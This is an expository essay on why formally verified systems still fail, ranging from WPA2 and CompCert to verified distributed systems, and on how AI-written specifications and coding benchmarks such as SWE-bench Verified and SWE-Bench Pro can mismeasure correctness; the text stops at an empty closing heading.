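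Cremers and colleagues did not settle whether an attacker can still make a device reinstall an old broadcast key and accept old broadcasts. Their model also leaves out errors in particular products, such as the Kr00k vulnerability, in which some Wi-Fi chips keep sending data after a device disconnects. *Small Leaks Sink Great Ships* (2026) extends the model to an attacker who can guess weak passwords. According to *Segment-Based Formal Verification of WiFi Fragmentation and Power Save Mode* (2023), earlier verification focused on authentication and key exchange, and researchers found the attacks on other Wi-Fi functions by manual analysis.

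### A binary search that overflows

A much smaller program shows the same kind of omission. Binary search finds a value in a sorted list by looking at the middle entry, discarding the half that cannot contain the value, and repeating. In his 1986 book *Programming Pearls*, Jon Bentley proved a version of it correct and tested it. In 2006 Joshua Bloch, who had written the version in Java's standard library, reported on Google's research blog that both programs had an error in the line that finds the middle:

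```java
int mid = (low + high) / 2;
```

The proof requires the middle position to lie between the two ends, which is true for mathematical whole numbers. Lean proves it in one step:

```lean
theorem mid_between (low high : Nat) (h : low ≤ high) :
    low ≤ (low + high) / 2 ∧ (low + high) / 2 ≤ high := by omega
```

A Java `int`, however, cannot exceed 2,147,483,647, and a sum above that wraps around to a negative number. In a list of 1.5 billion entries, the search first checks position 749,999,999. If the value is in the upper half, the next step adds 750,000,000 and 1,499,999,999. The sum should be 2,249,999,999 but wraps around to −2,044,967,297, so the program tries to read a negative position and crashes. Writing `low + (high - low) / 2` avoids the problem because no intermediate result is larger than `high`.

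The overflow error in Bentley's binary search went unnoticed for about twenty years, and the same error in Java's library went unnoticed for about nine, until it broke somebody's program. It can appear only in lists of about a billion entries or more, which were far beyond most computers in 1986. Bentley's assumption that the sum of two indices always fits in an integer did little harm at first but became dangerous as computer memory grew.

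### Testing a verified compiler

A *compiler* translates a program into instructions for a processor. CompCert is a compiler for most of the C language, with a machine-checked proof that the instructions do what the source program prescribes. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested CompCert and ten other compilers, including the main open-source ones, GCC and LLVM.

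Csmith generates random C programs for testing compilers. It has to avoid 191 cases in which the C standard leaves a program's behavior undefined, such as signed integer overflow. Each program prints a single number computed from its final data. Testers compile the same program with several compilers, and if the printed numbers differ, at least one compiler is wrong. Usually, the compiler that disagrees with the majority is the wrong one, so testers don't need to know the correct output in advance.

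Comparing compilers' outputs would miss an error they all shared, but Yang and colleagues never saw even two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong result. In Lean, however, a single false proof got past two independent proof checkers, the official kernel and nanoda.

In three years Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 errors, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently translated others wrongly. In CompCert they found six silent errors, all in its *front end*, the first stage of translation, which the proof did not cover. One involved this function:

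```c
int bar (unsigned x) {
  return -1 <= (1 && x);
}
```

A function that tests whether −1 is smaller than `1 && x` should return 1, because `1 && x` is either 0 or 1. The code CompCert generated returned 0 because it compared the two as unsigned numbers, which turns −1 into 4,294,967,295. Partly in response, CompCert's main developer extended the verified part to cover C's rules for converting between kinds of numbers.

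Two further errors came from the description of the PowerPC processor in CompCert's verified part. CompCert produced an instruction that reserved 44,432 bytes of memory, but the field for this number has only 16 bits and can represent at most 32,768 bytes. The formal description had no such limit, so the proof was valid for a processor slightly different from the real one. CompCert's developers had expected the assembler, the program that encodes the instructions, to reject numbers that were too large. It did, so neither error could produce a wrong program.

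The raw counts exaggerate CompCert's advantage because GCC and LLVM received most of the testing and their totals include crashes. The location of the errors is a better comparison. Csmith mainly targets the *middle end*, where a compiler rearranges a program to make it faster, and it found errors there in every compiler except CompCert. By early 2011 it could not find any wrong translations in CompCert's development version, despite about six years of processor time. This is strong evidence that CompCert correctly translates the parts of C that Csmith used, which did not include floating-point numbers, strings or recursion.

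### Three verified distributed systems

A distributed system keeps copies of its data on several computers so that it can continue when one fails. The computers have to agree on the order of changes even if messages arrive late, twice or never, and the protocols for this are notoriously hard to program. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined Verdi (54,000 lines), IronFleet (34,000) and Chapar (20,000), three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. They spent more than eight months reading the code, comparing the systems, and running them on a simulated faulty network and disk, and found 16 bugs.

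| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code that connects the system to the network and the disk | 11 | Chapar applies an update twice if the network delivers it twice |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification allows a server to carry out one request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's tools can approve an incorrect program |

Most of the 11 bugs in the connecting code came from wrong assumptions about the network or the disk. Verdi's server treated each network read as a complete request, and crashed when it got half of one. Verdi also saved a snapshot of its data every 1,000 operations, but it erased the old snapshot before the new one was safely on the disk, so a crash between the two steps lost the data.

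Duplicate updates caused a subtler error in Chapar. One client stored "NA" under a key and then replaced it with "Request". If the network delivered the first update again, the server restored "NA", and other clients saw the old value after they had already seen the effects of "Request". Chapar's proof was meant to rule this out, but the algorithm assumed a reliable network, and the connecting code used a network service that can duplicate and lose packets.

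One of the 11 bugs was in code that came from the verified program. When a Verdi server had been offline for more than 500,000 requests, a function that lists the missing entries called itself so many times that the leader ran out of stack memory and crashed. The proof covered the function's result but not its memory use.

Fonseca and colleagues demonstrated the gap in IronFleet's specification by changing seven lines of the server so that it no longer recognized repeated requests. The altered program still passed verification. If a client sent a request to add 1 to a counter, got no reply and sent it again, the counter could now go up by 2. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about this and that their definition of correctness did not include it, and they added a comment to the code. Anybody who relied on the theorem to rule out double counting would have misunderstood it.

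The other specification bug was in a test program that came with Chapar. In the program, one client uploads a photo and then posts "Uploaded". The program was supposed to check that a client who sees the post also sees the photo. Instead, it checked whether the post was empty, inside a branch that runs only if the post reads "Uploaded", so the check could never fail, much like a theorem with a vacuous statement.

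Fonseca and colleagues later built a set of testing tools that detects 13 of the 16 bugs. One tool disables pieces of a program and runs the verification again. If the proof still passes, the specification does not require the disabled piece. The empty-list sorting program would fail this test, and the method also suits specifications written by AI.

### Three kinds of failure

A *wrong model of the world* is a description of the machine, network or protocol that omits some of its real behavior. An *incomplete specification* omits something that users expect of the program. *Unverified surroundings* are the code and tools that a verified program depends on but that the proof does not cover. MIT's lecture notes *Study of correctness of verified systems*, on the work of Fonseca and colleagues, give similar causes and add that a specification can also guarantee too much.

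| Case | Kind of failure | Time until discovery | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| WPA2 handshake | Wrong model: no repeated messages | 12 years after the proof | A researcher reading code for another paper |
| Binary search | Wrong model: numbers of any size | About 20 years for Bentley's version, 9 for Java's | A user whose program failed, for Java's |
| CompCert on PowerPC | Wrong model: no limit on a number in an instruction | Not reported | Yang and colleagues, by random testing |
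| CompCert's front end | Unverified surroundings | Not reported | Yang and colleagues, by random testing |
| Verdi running out of memory | Wrong model: unlimited memory | About two years | Fonseca and colleagues |
| IronFleet's repeated requests | Incomplete specification | The developers already knew | Fonseca and colleagues made it public |
| Other code around Verdi and Chapar | Unverified surroundings | One to two years | Mostly Fonseca and colleagues |

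WPA2 also lacked a requirement about installing keys, but the model is the more basic fault, because the requirement would have been true in that model. Other cases can also be classified differently. Fonseca and colleagues, for example, count the memory failure among the bugs in Verdi's surroundings because it depends on the system that runs the code.

The errors in WPA2 and the binary search lasted longest, and people had the least reason to look for them. Vanhoef found the WPA2 flaw by accident, and the binary search failed only when somebody ran it on a large enough list. Fonseca and colleagues, who deliberately tested the assumptions behind the proofs, found errors in months. Seven rows are too few to support a general rule, and little-used systems may contain undiscovered errors.

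These failures also need different repairs. An unverified part can be tested directly or brought within the proof, as CompCert's conversions were. Finding what an incomplete specification omits takes someone who knows what users expect, or a tool that disables parts of the program. A wrong model is harder to detect because every theorem about it can be correct. The most useful check is whether the model reproduces known failures, as the model by Cremers and colleagues does with KRACK.

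### Errors inside the verified parts

Verification did remove errors from the parts it covered. Fonseca and colleagues searched for mistakes in the agreement protocols and found none in eight months. They found many such mistakes among the known bugs in mature distributed systems without proofs. CompCert had no errors in the stage where Csmith found errors in every other compiler it tested. Nobody has broken the secrecy or authentication of the WPA2 handshake as He and colleagues modeled them.

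The absence of errors in the verified parts is partly to be expected, because a program with a valid proof cannot violate its specification within the model. It is still informative, because the models of compilers and protocols were accurate enough for the proofs to apply to real programs, and because ordinary testing leaves many errors in these difficult parts. Verification can also find errors in a specification. *What a Mesh* (2026), the first formal verification of the authentication protocol in WPA3, the successor to WPA2, uncovered previously unknown vulnerabilities in the text of the standard.

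Neither comparison is a controlled experiment. The verified systems are smaller than their rivals, and their developers were probably unusually careful, so proof may not explain the whole difference. The remaining errors can also be serious. Nine of the 11 bugs in the connecting code made servers crash or hang, although these systems are meant to keep running when a computer fails. But this code is short, typically a few hundred lines, so a team that has already verified the rest can test it thoroughly.

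## Programs, specifications and proofs written by AI

People wrote the specifications of CompCert, IronFleet and Verdi. An AI model can now write a program, its specification and the proof that the two agree in a single session. The verifier then checks the model's code only against the model's own description of the task. If the model misunderstood the task, both can contain the same mistake, and there is no independent specification to compare them with.

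*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg et al., 2025) uses the term *vericoding* for AI generation of verified code from a formal specification, as opposed to *vibe coding* from a description in ordinary language. Besides Lean, most experiments use Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, or Verus, a verifier for Rust. In both, the specification is written next to the code, with a `requires` clause that limits the inputs and an `ensures` clause that gives a condition on the output. An automated solver then looks for the proof, often with hints from the programmer.

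### Weak and copied specifications

Dafny accepts this method, which should return the largest number in a list:

```dafny
method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |nums| > 0
  ensures m >= 0
{
  m := 0;
}
```

A program meant to return the largest number in a list returns 0 for [5, 3, 7]. Its proof is valid because the specification requires only that the output not be negative. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example. Requiring a nonnegative output would also reject a correct program, which must return −5 for [−5]. A faithful specification has two `ensures` clauses for the output m: m is in the list, and no number in the list is larger than m. The first clause alone would allow any number in the list, and the second alone would allow any number at least as large as the maximum.

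A precise specification can also be wrong, especially if a model writes it by looking at the code. This method should remove the first element of a list:

```dafny
method RemoveFront(a: seq<int>) returns (c: seq<int>)
  requires |a| > 0
  ensures c == a[..|a| - 1]
{
  c := a[..|a| - 1];
}
```

A faulty specification clause from a test case in *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) uses the expression `a[..|a| - 1]`, which keeps everything except the last element, so [3, 1, 2] becomes [3, 1]. The specification allows exactly one output for each input, and that output is wrong. Dafny only has to check that the expression equals itself, so it verifies the buggy code.

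Models find it easier to write specifications that verify when they can see the code. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) compares specifications that models wrote for correct C programs from different kinds of information. Models that saw only the code did best, and about 61% of their specifications for programs with simple control flow verified. Models that saw only the requirement and the function's signature did worst. For one class of more complex programs, 5 of their 663 specifications verified. Copying the code's behavior into the specification did no harm here because the programs were correct, but if a program had a bug, the same method would produce a specification that included the bug.

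*VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) measured whether specifications were faithful, not whether they verified. By this measure, giving models the correct code helped little or made the results slightly worse. The two studies used different languages and models, but they suggest that a high verification rate can come from specifications that describe the code rather than the task.

### Proving a given specification

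The benchmark by Bursuc and colleagues contains 12,504 specifications: 7,141 in Lean, 3,029 in Dafny and 2,334 in Verus. Nine models had to write a program and a proof for each specification they received. On most tasks they had five attempts and saw the verifier's error messages in between. At least one model succeeded on 82% of the Dafny tasks, 44% of the Verus tasks and 27% of the Lean tasks. The Lean percentage excludes 4,006 tasks whose specifications were weaker and allowed more trivial solutions.

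In *AlgoVeri*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) posed the same 77 classical algorithms in all three languages and found the same order, with 40.3% solved in Dafny, 24.7% in Verus and 7.8% in Lean. Dafny has integers with no upper limit and a solver that does most of the proving. Verus programs use Rust's fixed-size integers, so the proof has to rule out overflow. In Lean the model has to construct the proof itself.

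Bursuc and colleagues also gave the models a description in ordinary language on 157 tasks, which made no significant difference. A prover needs only the formal specification, so its success is not evidence that the specification matches the description.

VERINA scores each step separately on 189 Lean tasks, and *VeriContest* (2026) does the same for about a thousand programming-contest problems in Rust. The table shows the best models' results with one attempt per task.

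| Benchmark | Best model | Right program | Faithful specification | Proof for a given specification | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERINA (2025) | o3 | 72.6% | 52.3% | 4.9% | 3.2% |
| VeriContest (May 2026) | GPT-5.5 | 92.2% | 48.3% | 14.0% | 5.3% |

Proof was the bottleneck in both benchmarks, but by October it no longer was. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) translated the Rust programs and their specifications into Lean, which gave 1,325 theorems for 1,007 problems. Claude Opus 5.5 proved all of them in about 35 hours, at a median cost of $1.20 each. The pipeline accepted a proof only if the theorem statement was unchanged and the proof used no axioms beyond Lean's standard three.

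Opus's result can't be compared directly with GPT-5.5's 14%, because Opus worked in Lean and could check and revise each proof up to 40 times. But when Serbanuta and colleagues reran the benchmark's own Verus task on the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs, Opus 5.5 failed on only one.

Translating the specifications into Lean could have weakened them. Serbanuta and colleagues ran 658 of the translated specifications against the benchmark's tests, and an AI agent compared 211 others with the originals. Neither check found an error. Nobody checked the remaining 138 individually.

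### How to test a specification

Like a program, a specification can be tested on cases with known right answers. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) uses four kinds of test. Its example is a search for the leftmost position of a number in a sorted list, counting from 0, which returns −1 if the number is absent.

| Test | Example | Faithful specification | Faulty specification that the test exposes |
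|---|---|---|---|
| Valid input | list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 | accepts | requires each number to be larger than the one before |
| Invalid input | list 3, 2, 3 | rejects | checks only the length of the list |
| Right output | −1 for the number 24 in the first list | accepts | allows only positions that contain the number |
| Wrong output | 3 for the number 20 in the first list | rejects | allows any position that contains the number |

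Specifications in Verus are logical formulas that a computer can't normally run, so Agarwal and colleagues extended a Verus feature that turns them into Rust code. They took 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site. Their tests include "hacks", inputs that contestants designed to break each other's programs, which exposed faulty specifications that the official tests missed. Passing the tests is still only evidence that a specification is faithful, and the success rate fell steadily as the researchers added tests. A language model that judged the specifications by reading them missed 26% of the failures that the tests caught.

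*Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) uses a simpler test to find incomplete specifications in Dafny. When one method calls another, Dafny uses only the called method's specification, not its body. Suppose a test calls `Max([5, 3, 7])` and asserts that the result is 7. If the specification is only `m >= 0`, Dafny cannot prove the assertion, because 0 and 12 would also satisfy the specification. The assertion does follow from the two-clause specification.

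A specification must also be *satisfiable*, meaning that some input meets its `requires` clauses and that every such input has at least one permitted output. A verified program shows that the permitted outputs exist, because it produces one for every such input. It doesn't show that any input meets the `requires` clauses, because any program verifies if those clauses contradict each other. To check for this, Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, add the statement `assert false` and run Dafny again. If Dafny can prove it, the conditions contradict each other and the specification is vacuous.

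Their main test checks whether a specification is *weak*, meaning that it permits two different outputs for the same input. Their tool makes small changes to the program, keeps the altered versions that still verify, and looks for an input on which one of them returns a different output from the original. One method in their collection computes how many rungs must be added to a ladder so that no step is longer than a given distance, but its specification requires only a result of at least 0. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original returns 462, and a version that always returns 0 also verifies.

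The tool shows that a specification is *strong* by using Dafny to prove that two calls with the same input return the same output. The proof can use only the specification, so if it succeeds, the specification permits only one output for each input.

A strong specification can still be unfaithful. `RemoveFront` has a strong specification, and the test would not catch its bug. A faithful specification can also be weak by this definition, because a task such as "find any shortest route between two cities" should permit several outputs. The tests with known right and wrong outputs cover both cases if someone other than the model supplies the outputs.

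### How often the specifications are wrong

Vempaty and colleagues report an extreme case. They tested Claude Opus 4.7 on 164 simple programming tasks, using an existing pipeline in which a model writes a program in Dafny and translates it into Python. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the answers, but 94.7% of the accepted ones had no `ensures` clause. The pipeline's prompt contained an example without one, so this result reflects the prompt more than the model. Dafny still checked that the programs terminate and make no invalid array accesses, but a reader who saw only the 99.1% figure would think it had checked much more.

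Their own pipeline requires every verified component to have an `ensures` clause that refers to a separately written specification. Still, 11.5% of its 1,080 fully verified programs on one Rust benchmark failed hidden tests, as did 14.8% of 1,545 on another. Some of these failures could come from the translation into Rust or from the tests themselves. A correct program can have a weak specification too. Of 1,316 verified programs that passed the hidden tests, only 535 had specifications that passed a further check against right and wrong outputs.

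| Specifications | Result |
|---|---|
| Successful answers in the vericoding benchmark, a sample that people read | about 9% too weak, another 15% badly translated |
| 581 contest problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.2% failed the tests |
| The same problems, other leading models | 42.2% to 48.9% failed |
| 3,910 verified Dafny methods in two benchmarks | 85.0% weak |
| 1,316 verified programs that passed hidden tests | 59.3% failed the check of the specification |

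The rates differ so much partly because the studies count different faults. The 85% includes every specification that leaves any freedom in the output, even when the task itself allows that freedom. The 9% comes only from successful answers, and weak specifications are probably overrepresented among them because they are easier to satisfy.

Some low scores reflect the difficulty of the scoring method. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) required a machine-checked proof that a specification accepts each correct output. The best model scored 28.05% on 164 problems. On the same test, the best AI prover completed the proofs for only 30.49% of specifications that experts had written and reviewed, so 28% is close to the highest score this method could have given.

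The reference specifications in *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) had a similar problem. For each of the benchmark's 161 Lean problems, the model writes a specification and proves it equivalent to a hidden one written by people, then writes a program and proves that it satisfies the hidden specification. In 2025 the best systems completed 1 of the 161. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, ran three AI agents on the benchmark, and the best completed 59. The researchers found that 80 of the 161 human-written specifications were wrong, and CLEVER's developers accepted all of these findings.

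The people who wrote these specifications had misinterpreted the description in 21 problems. In 48 they had expressed it incorrectly in Lean. The most common mistake, in 15 problems, was writing "and" where the task needs "if". Suppose a function should return the largest number if the list is not empty. A specification that requires the list to be non-empty *and* the output to be its largest number is false for the empty list, whatever the program returns, so no program satisfies it. CLEVER's equivalence test doesn't work for such specifications, because any two specifications that no program can satisfy count as equivalent. Sosso and colleagues found two cases in which Claude had proved such an equivalence.

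Trying to prove programs correct exposed only about half of the wrong specifications. For 34 wrong specifications, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a program and proved that it met the specification. Comparing two independently written specifications was a better way to find errors.

The agents' specifications were much better than CLEVER's scoring suggested. Sosso and colleagues judged that Claude had written an acceptable specification for 98.8% of the problems in at least one of its runs, while the benchmark accepted 41.6%. The 98.8% figure depends on judgments by the agents, which the researchers inspected, and the problems are simple. Agarwal and colleagues ran tests on harder problems, and the best model passed 77.8%.

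### Bugs around a verified compression program

In 2026 ten AI agents wrote and verified lean-zip, a Lean version of the compression library zlib. Its main theorem is that, for any data smaller than one gigabyte, compressing and then decompressing returns the original data. Functions that return their input unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, but lean-zip has further proofs about the compression format.

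*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes an experiment in April in which Claude attacked the program. Its author first removed all the theorems and documentation, because Claude might have given up early if it had known that the code was verified. Claude used *fuzzing*, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically altered inputs and watching for crashes and memory errors. It made 105 million runs over about 19 hours and found two bugs.

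One bug was in the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives. Each file in an archive has a header that gives its compressed size, and lean-zip requested that much memory without checking this number against the archive's actual size. A 156-byte archive whose header gave a size of several exabytes therefore crashed the program. The usual `unzip` program makes this check. The agents had proved nothing about this part of lean-zip.

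The other bug was in Lean's runtime. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserved only 23 bytes but could copy in far more data, overwriting other memory. An archive with this number in its header was enough to trigger the bug, which affected every version of Lean 4 at the time. The binary search had the same arithmetic error, but this one was in code that every Lean proof about a running program assumes is correct.

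Neither bug contradicts the theorem, which concerns compression and decompression as Lean defines them. Claude found no memory errors in the code that Lean generated from the agents' program, partly because Lean rules out many memory errors even in programs without theorems. The fuzzing did not test whether the decompressed data was correct, a property that the theorem covers.

### When reading the specification is enough

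Supporters of vericoding expect that people will read the specification and leave the program and the proof to AI. The statement of the lean-zip theorem fits in a few lines and covers a whole compression library. Proofs can be much longer. In the run by Serbanuta and colleagues, Claude needed about 150 lines to prove that a short function reverses the digits of a number.

For small functions, the specification is only modestly shorter than the code. The median VERINA task has 4 lines of specification and 9 lines of code, and the longest specification, at 62 lines, is longer than the longest program, at 38. Some tasks have no shorter description than the algorithm itself. Thakur and colleagues left out a problem about MD5, a standard checksum, partly because its specification would have had to describe the exact computation. The specification for reversing digits is also a small program that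 reverses digits, but it is still useful because it works with numbers of any size. A proof that the Rust version matches it therefore rules out overflow in the Rust version.

People can also miss errors when they read a short specification. Writing each CLEVER specification took about 25 minutes and a colleague's review took another 15, but half the specifications were still wrong. In one benchmark that Silva and colleagues examined, people had labeled 218 specifications as strong or weak, and 19 of those they labeled strong were weak. For 13 CLEVER problems, the requirements were ambiguous. The reference specification was reasonable, but the agents had chosen another reasonable reading, most often of what should happen for unusual inputs. A proof cannot determine what the program should do in those cases, so someone has to decide.

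Amster and colleagues translate Dafny specifications back into English for readers who don't know Dafny, a method other researchers have tried on Lean statements. For `RemoveFront`, the English version describes a list without its last element, so the mismatch with the requirement is obvious. They tested the method on 362 Dafny specifications, 182 of which had planted errors that the verifier had accepted. It caught 94.5% of the errors and wrongly flagged about 8% of the faithful specifications. Planted errors may be easier to find than those a model makes by itself. A person also still has to write the requirement that the translation is compared with, and it has to state what the user wants.

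## SWE-bench Verified and tests that judge wrongly

Most AI-written code has no formal specification, so people check it with tests. From 2024 to early 2026, SWE-bench was the best-known measure of how well AI systems program. It takes real bug reports from open-source projects and uses each project's own tests to decide whether an AI system has fixed the bug, so its scores are only as accurate as those tests.

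### How a bug report becomes a task

Programmers on GitHub, a code-sharing website, report a bug by opening an *issue*. Someone then proposes a fix in a *pull request*, a set of changes that the project's maintainers review and can merge into the main code. A good pull request also includes tests for the change. Carlos Jimenez, John Yang and colleagues built SWE-bench in 2023 from resolved issues in 12 Python projects. The AI system gets the issue's text and the code from before the fix, and edits the code without seeing the tests.

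To count as a solution, an edit (a *patch*) must then pass two sets of tests, as OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains. The *fail-to-pass* tests fail on the old code and pass once the human fix is in place, so they check that the bug is gone. The *pass-to-pass* tests pass both before and after the human fix, so they check that the edit has broken nothing else.

For example, in the mathematics library SymPy, the function `kernS` crashed on the text `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The fail-to-pass test calls the function on this text and compares the result with the correct expression, so any reasonable fix passes.

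The method guarantees only that each task's tests accept the human fix. They may reject other fixes, because the programmer who wrote the tests was checking one particular change.

### The screening of 2024

In one task from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, a user reported that a text-processing class ignored its `copy` option and asked whether he was missing something. The maintainers decided to retire the option, and their test checks for a warning with one exact wording, including the version numbers. They settled on that wording in the pull request discussion, which the AI system can't read. A system that makes the option work instead of retiring it fails the test.

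To remove such tasks, OpenAI and the developers of SWE-bench had 93 programmers review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three programmers rated each task from 0 to 3 on whether the issue was too vague and on whether the fail-to-pass tests would reject valid fixes. A task was removed if any of the three gave it a 2 or a 3 or reported another major problem. The programmers objected to the issue text in 38.3% of the tasks and to the tests in 61.1%, and the screening removed 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI chose 500 of the remaining 540 or so and named them SWE-bench Verified.

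GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the new one. Part of the increase came from the new benchmark's easier tasks, since fewer than 10% of its 500 would take an engineer more than an hour. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the screening had removed impossible tasks.

The programmers had no rating for tests that accept wrong fixes. They could mention the problem only in a free-text field.

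### The tasks that a model kept failing

By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures were the models' fault, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least 82 of these tasks (59.4%) had serious faults in the tests or the description.

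In 49 tasks, the tests require an implementation detail that the description does not mention. OpenAI calls these tests *narrow*. One task concerns pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of the classes in a Python program. The issue reports that pyreverse ignores type hints, so a parameter written as `a: str = None` appears in the diagram without its type. The person who fixed this put the new code in a helper function and imported it in the test file:

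```python
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

The issue never mentions `get_annotation`. If an AI system writes the same logic under another name or in another file, this import fails and Python runs none of the tests in the test file. The task then counts as failed even if the diagram is correct.

In 26 tasks, the tests cover a feature that the description does not request. OpenAI calls these tests *wide*. One of these tasks concerns SymPy's function `nthroot_mod`, which finds the numbers x for which xⁿ and a given number a leave the same remainder when divided by p. According to the issue, the function misses the answer x = 0 for n = 5, a = 17 · 17 and p = 17, where the remainder of a is 0. Handling this special case takes a few lines of code.

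The pull request, however, closed three issues and extended the function to divisors that are not prime. For example, x² leaves remainder 1 when divided by 15 if x is 1, 4, 11 or 14. SWE-bench took the task description from only one issue but the tests from the whole pull request. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the reported bug and then failed the tests for the other two issues.

The remaining seven tasks had other faults.

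The 138 tasks were not a random sample, so the figure of 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. A test that rejects correct fixes makes models fail, so a list of frequent failures will contain most such tests. The 82 tasks with faulty tests are 16.4% of the full 500, which is a better estimate of the minimum share of faulty tasks in the benchmark. An AI system that failed all 82 could score no more than 83.6%, so a best score of 80.9% left little room for improvement.

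### Solutions the models had already seen

SWE-bench's projects are public, and AI companies train models on public code. OpenAI first suspected a problem when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One task's tests required a new parameter named `edit_only` in the web framework Django, although the task description didn't specify it. The model's written reasoning included a recollection that Django had added a parameter with this name around version 4.1.

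OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns, trying different prompts to find out what they remembered. GPT-5.2 reproduced the new line of code from the human fix when given the end of an issue's title. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted, word for word, a comment from the changed code. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, recited the description and the corrected pattern for valid usernames. Because GPT-5 could see the solutions and could have leaked them, another model checked the strongest cases for leaks and people read the transcripts.

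These examples show that every model tested had seen some solutions, but not how many. A model that recalls a fix when questioned also may not have used it to solve the task. But on a task with a narrow test, such as `edit_only`, a weaker programmer who remembered the fix could pass while a capable one who had never seen it would fail, so the score measures recall. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and advised others to do the same.

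### Wrong patches that pass

OpenAI's audit started from failures, so it could not find tests that accept wrong patches. Researchers find those by adding tests and rerunning the accepted patches.

In 2023, Jiawei Liu and colleagues used EvalPlus, a tool that generates extra test inputs, to add tests to HumanEval, a collection of 164 short Python tasks. The new version had about 80 times as many tests, and models' pass rates fell by up to 28.9%. The original tests had too few inputs, like a sorting test that checks only the empty list.

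UTBoost, which Boxi Yu and colleagues published in 2025, uses a language model to read a project's code and write further tests for the bug reported in a SWE-bench task. The researchers found 36 tasks whose tests were insufficient and 345 wrong patches that the benchmark had counted as solutions. Correcting these errors affected 24.4% of the entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard.

You Wang, Michael Pradel and Zhongxin Liu found a simpler cause in the same year. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. When they ran the projects' complete test suites, 7.8% of the patches that SWE-bench had counted as correct failed. Including other weaknesses, they estimated that the benchmark overstated success by 6.2 percentage points.

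Some tests in SWE-bench Verified therefore rejected correct patches, and others accepted wrong ones. These errors do not cancel out because they affect different tasks, and a developer who tunes a system to the score may tune it to both kinds of error.

### SWE-Bench Pro and its audits

In the same article, OpenAI recommended *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) as a successor. It contains 1,865 longer tasks that the company Scale AI built and had people check. To make it less likely that models had seen the solutions, the company used private commercial code and projects whose licenses require anyone who redistributes the code to share it on the same terms. It published 731 of the tasks. To avoid narrow tests, it added a list of requirements to each description, with details such as the names the tests use.

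One day after OpenAI's recommendation, the blog post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported an audit of 100 random tasks, analyzed with Claude. The most common fault was tests that barely check the requested feature. In one task from the forum software NodeBB, users should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply an email address, so a patch that still requires one would pass.

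Another task requires a wrong answer. The program flipt has an operator, "is not one of", that checks whether a value is missing from a list. Its developers first wrote it to do the same as "is one of". They later fixed this, but the benchmark kept the tests from the original change. The number 3 is not in the list 5, 3.14159, 4, so the operator should return true, but the test expects false and a correct program fails.

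The post also criticizes the added requirements, which often contain details that no test checks. Readers therefore have to follow instructions that don't affect the score.

In its own audit, published in May, the company Datacurve found that SWE-Bench Pro's tests accepted wrong patches 8% of the time and rejected correct ones 25% of the time. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random, had ten model configurations attempt each task three times, and used a language model to judge whether each patch solved the problem.

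Such errors reduce the measured differences between models. If these error rates apply to all tasks, a model that always writes correct patches would score 75%, because the tests would reject a quarter of them. A model that is right 80% of the time would score about 62%, and one that is right 60% of the time would score about 48%, so a 20-point difference would shrink to about 13 points.

Datacurve also used the audit to introduce its competing benchmark, DeepSWE, for which the same method gave error rates of 0.3% and 1.1%. Thirty tasks are a small sample, and the language model's verdicts can also be wrong. The comparison is still useful because the model judged both benchmarks in the same way, but someone outside Datacurve should repeat it.

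OpenAI examined all 731 public tasks and withdrew its recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. In one review, AI agents that could run the code judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of all 731), with a researcher making the final decision. In another, five engineers independently reviewed each task, and 249 were judged broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. The true share may be higher because nobody examined the other 445 tasks as closely.

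The engineers found tests with too little coverage in 9.4% of the tasks, while the agents found them in only 4.1%. This is the fault that the 2024 screening had not rated.

The best score on the public tasks had meanwhile risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A score of 80.3% is about 587 tasks, but only about 512 were sound, so the best model must have passed at least about 75 of the roughly 220 broken tasks, through weak tests, good guesses or memory. Broken tasks count toward the score whether or not they can be solved.

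### Repairing a task

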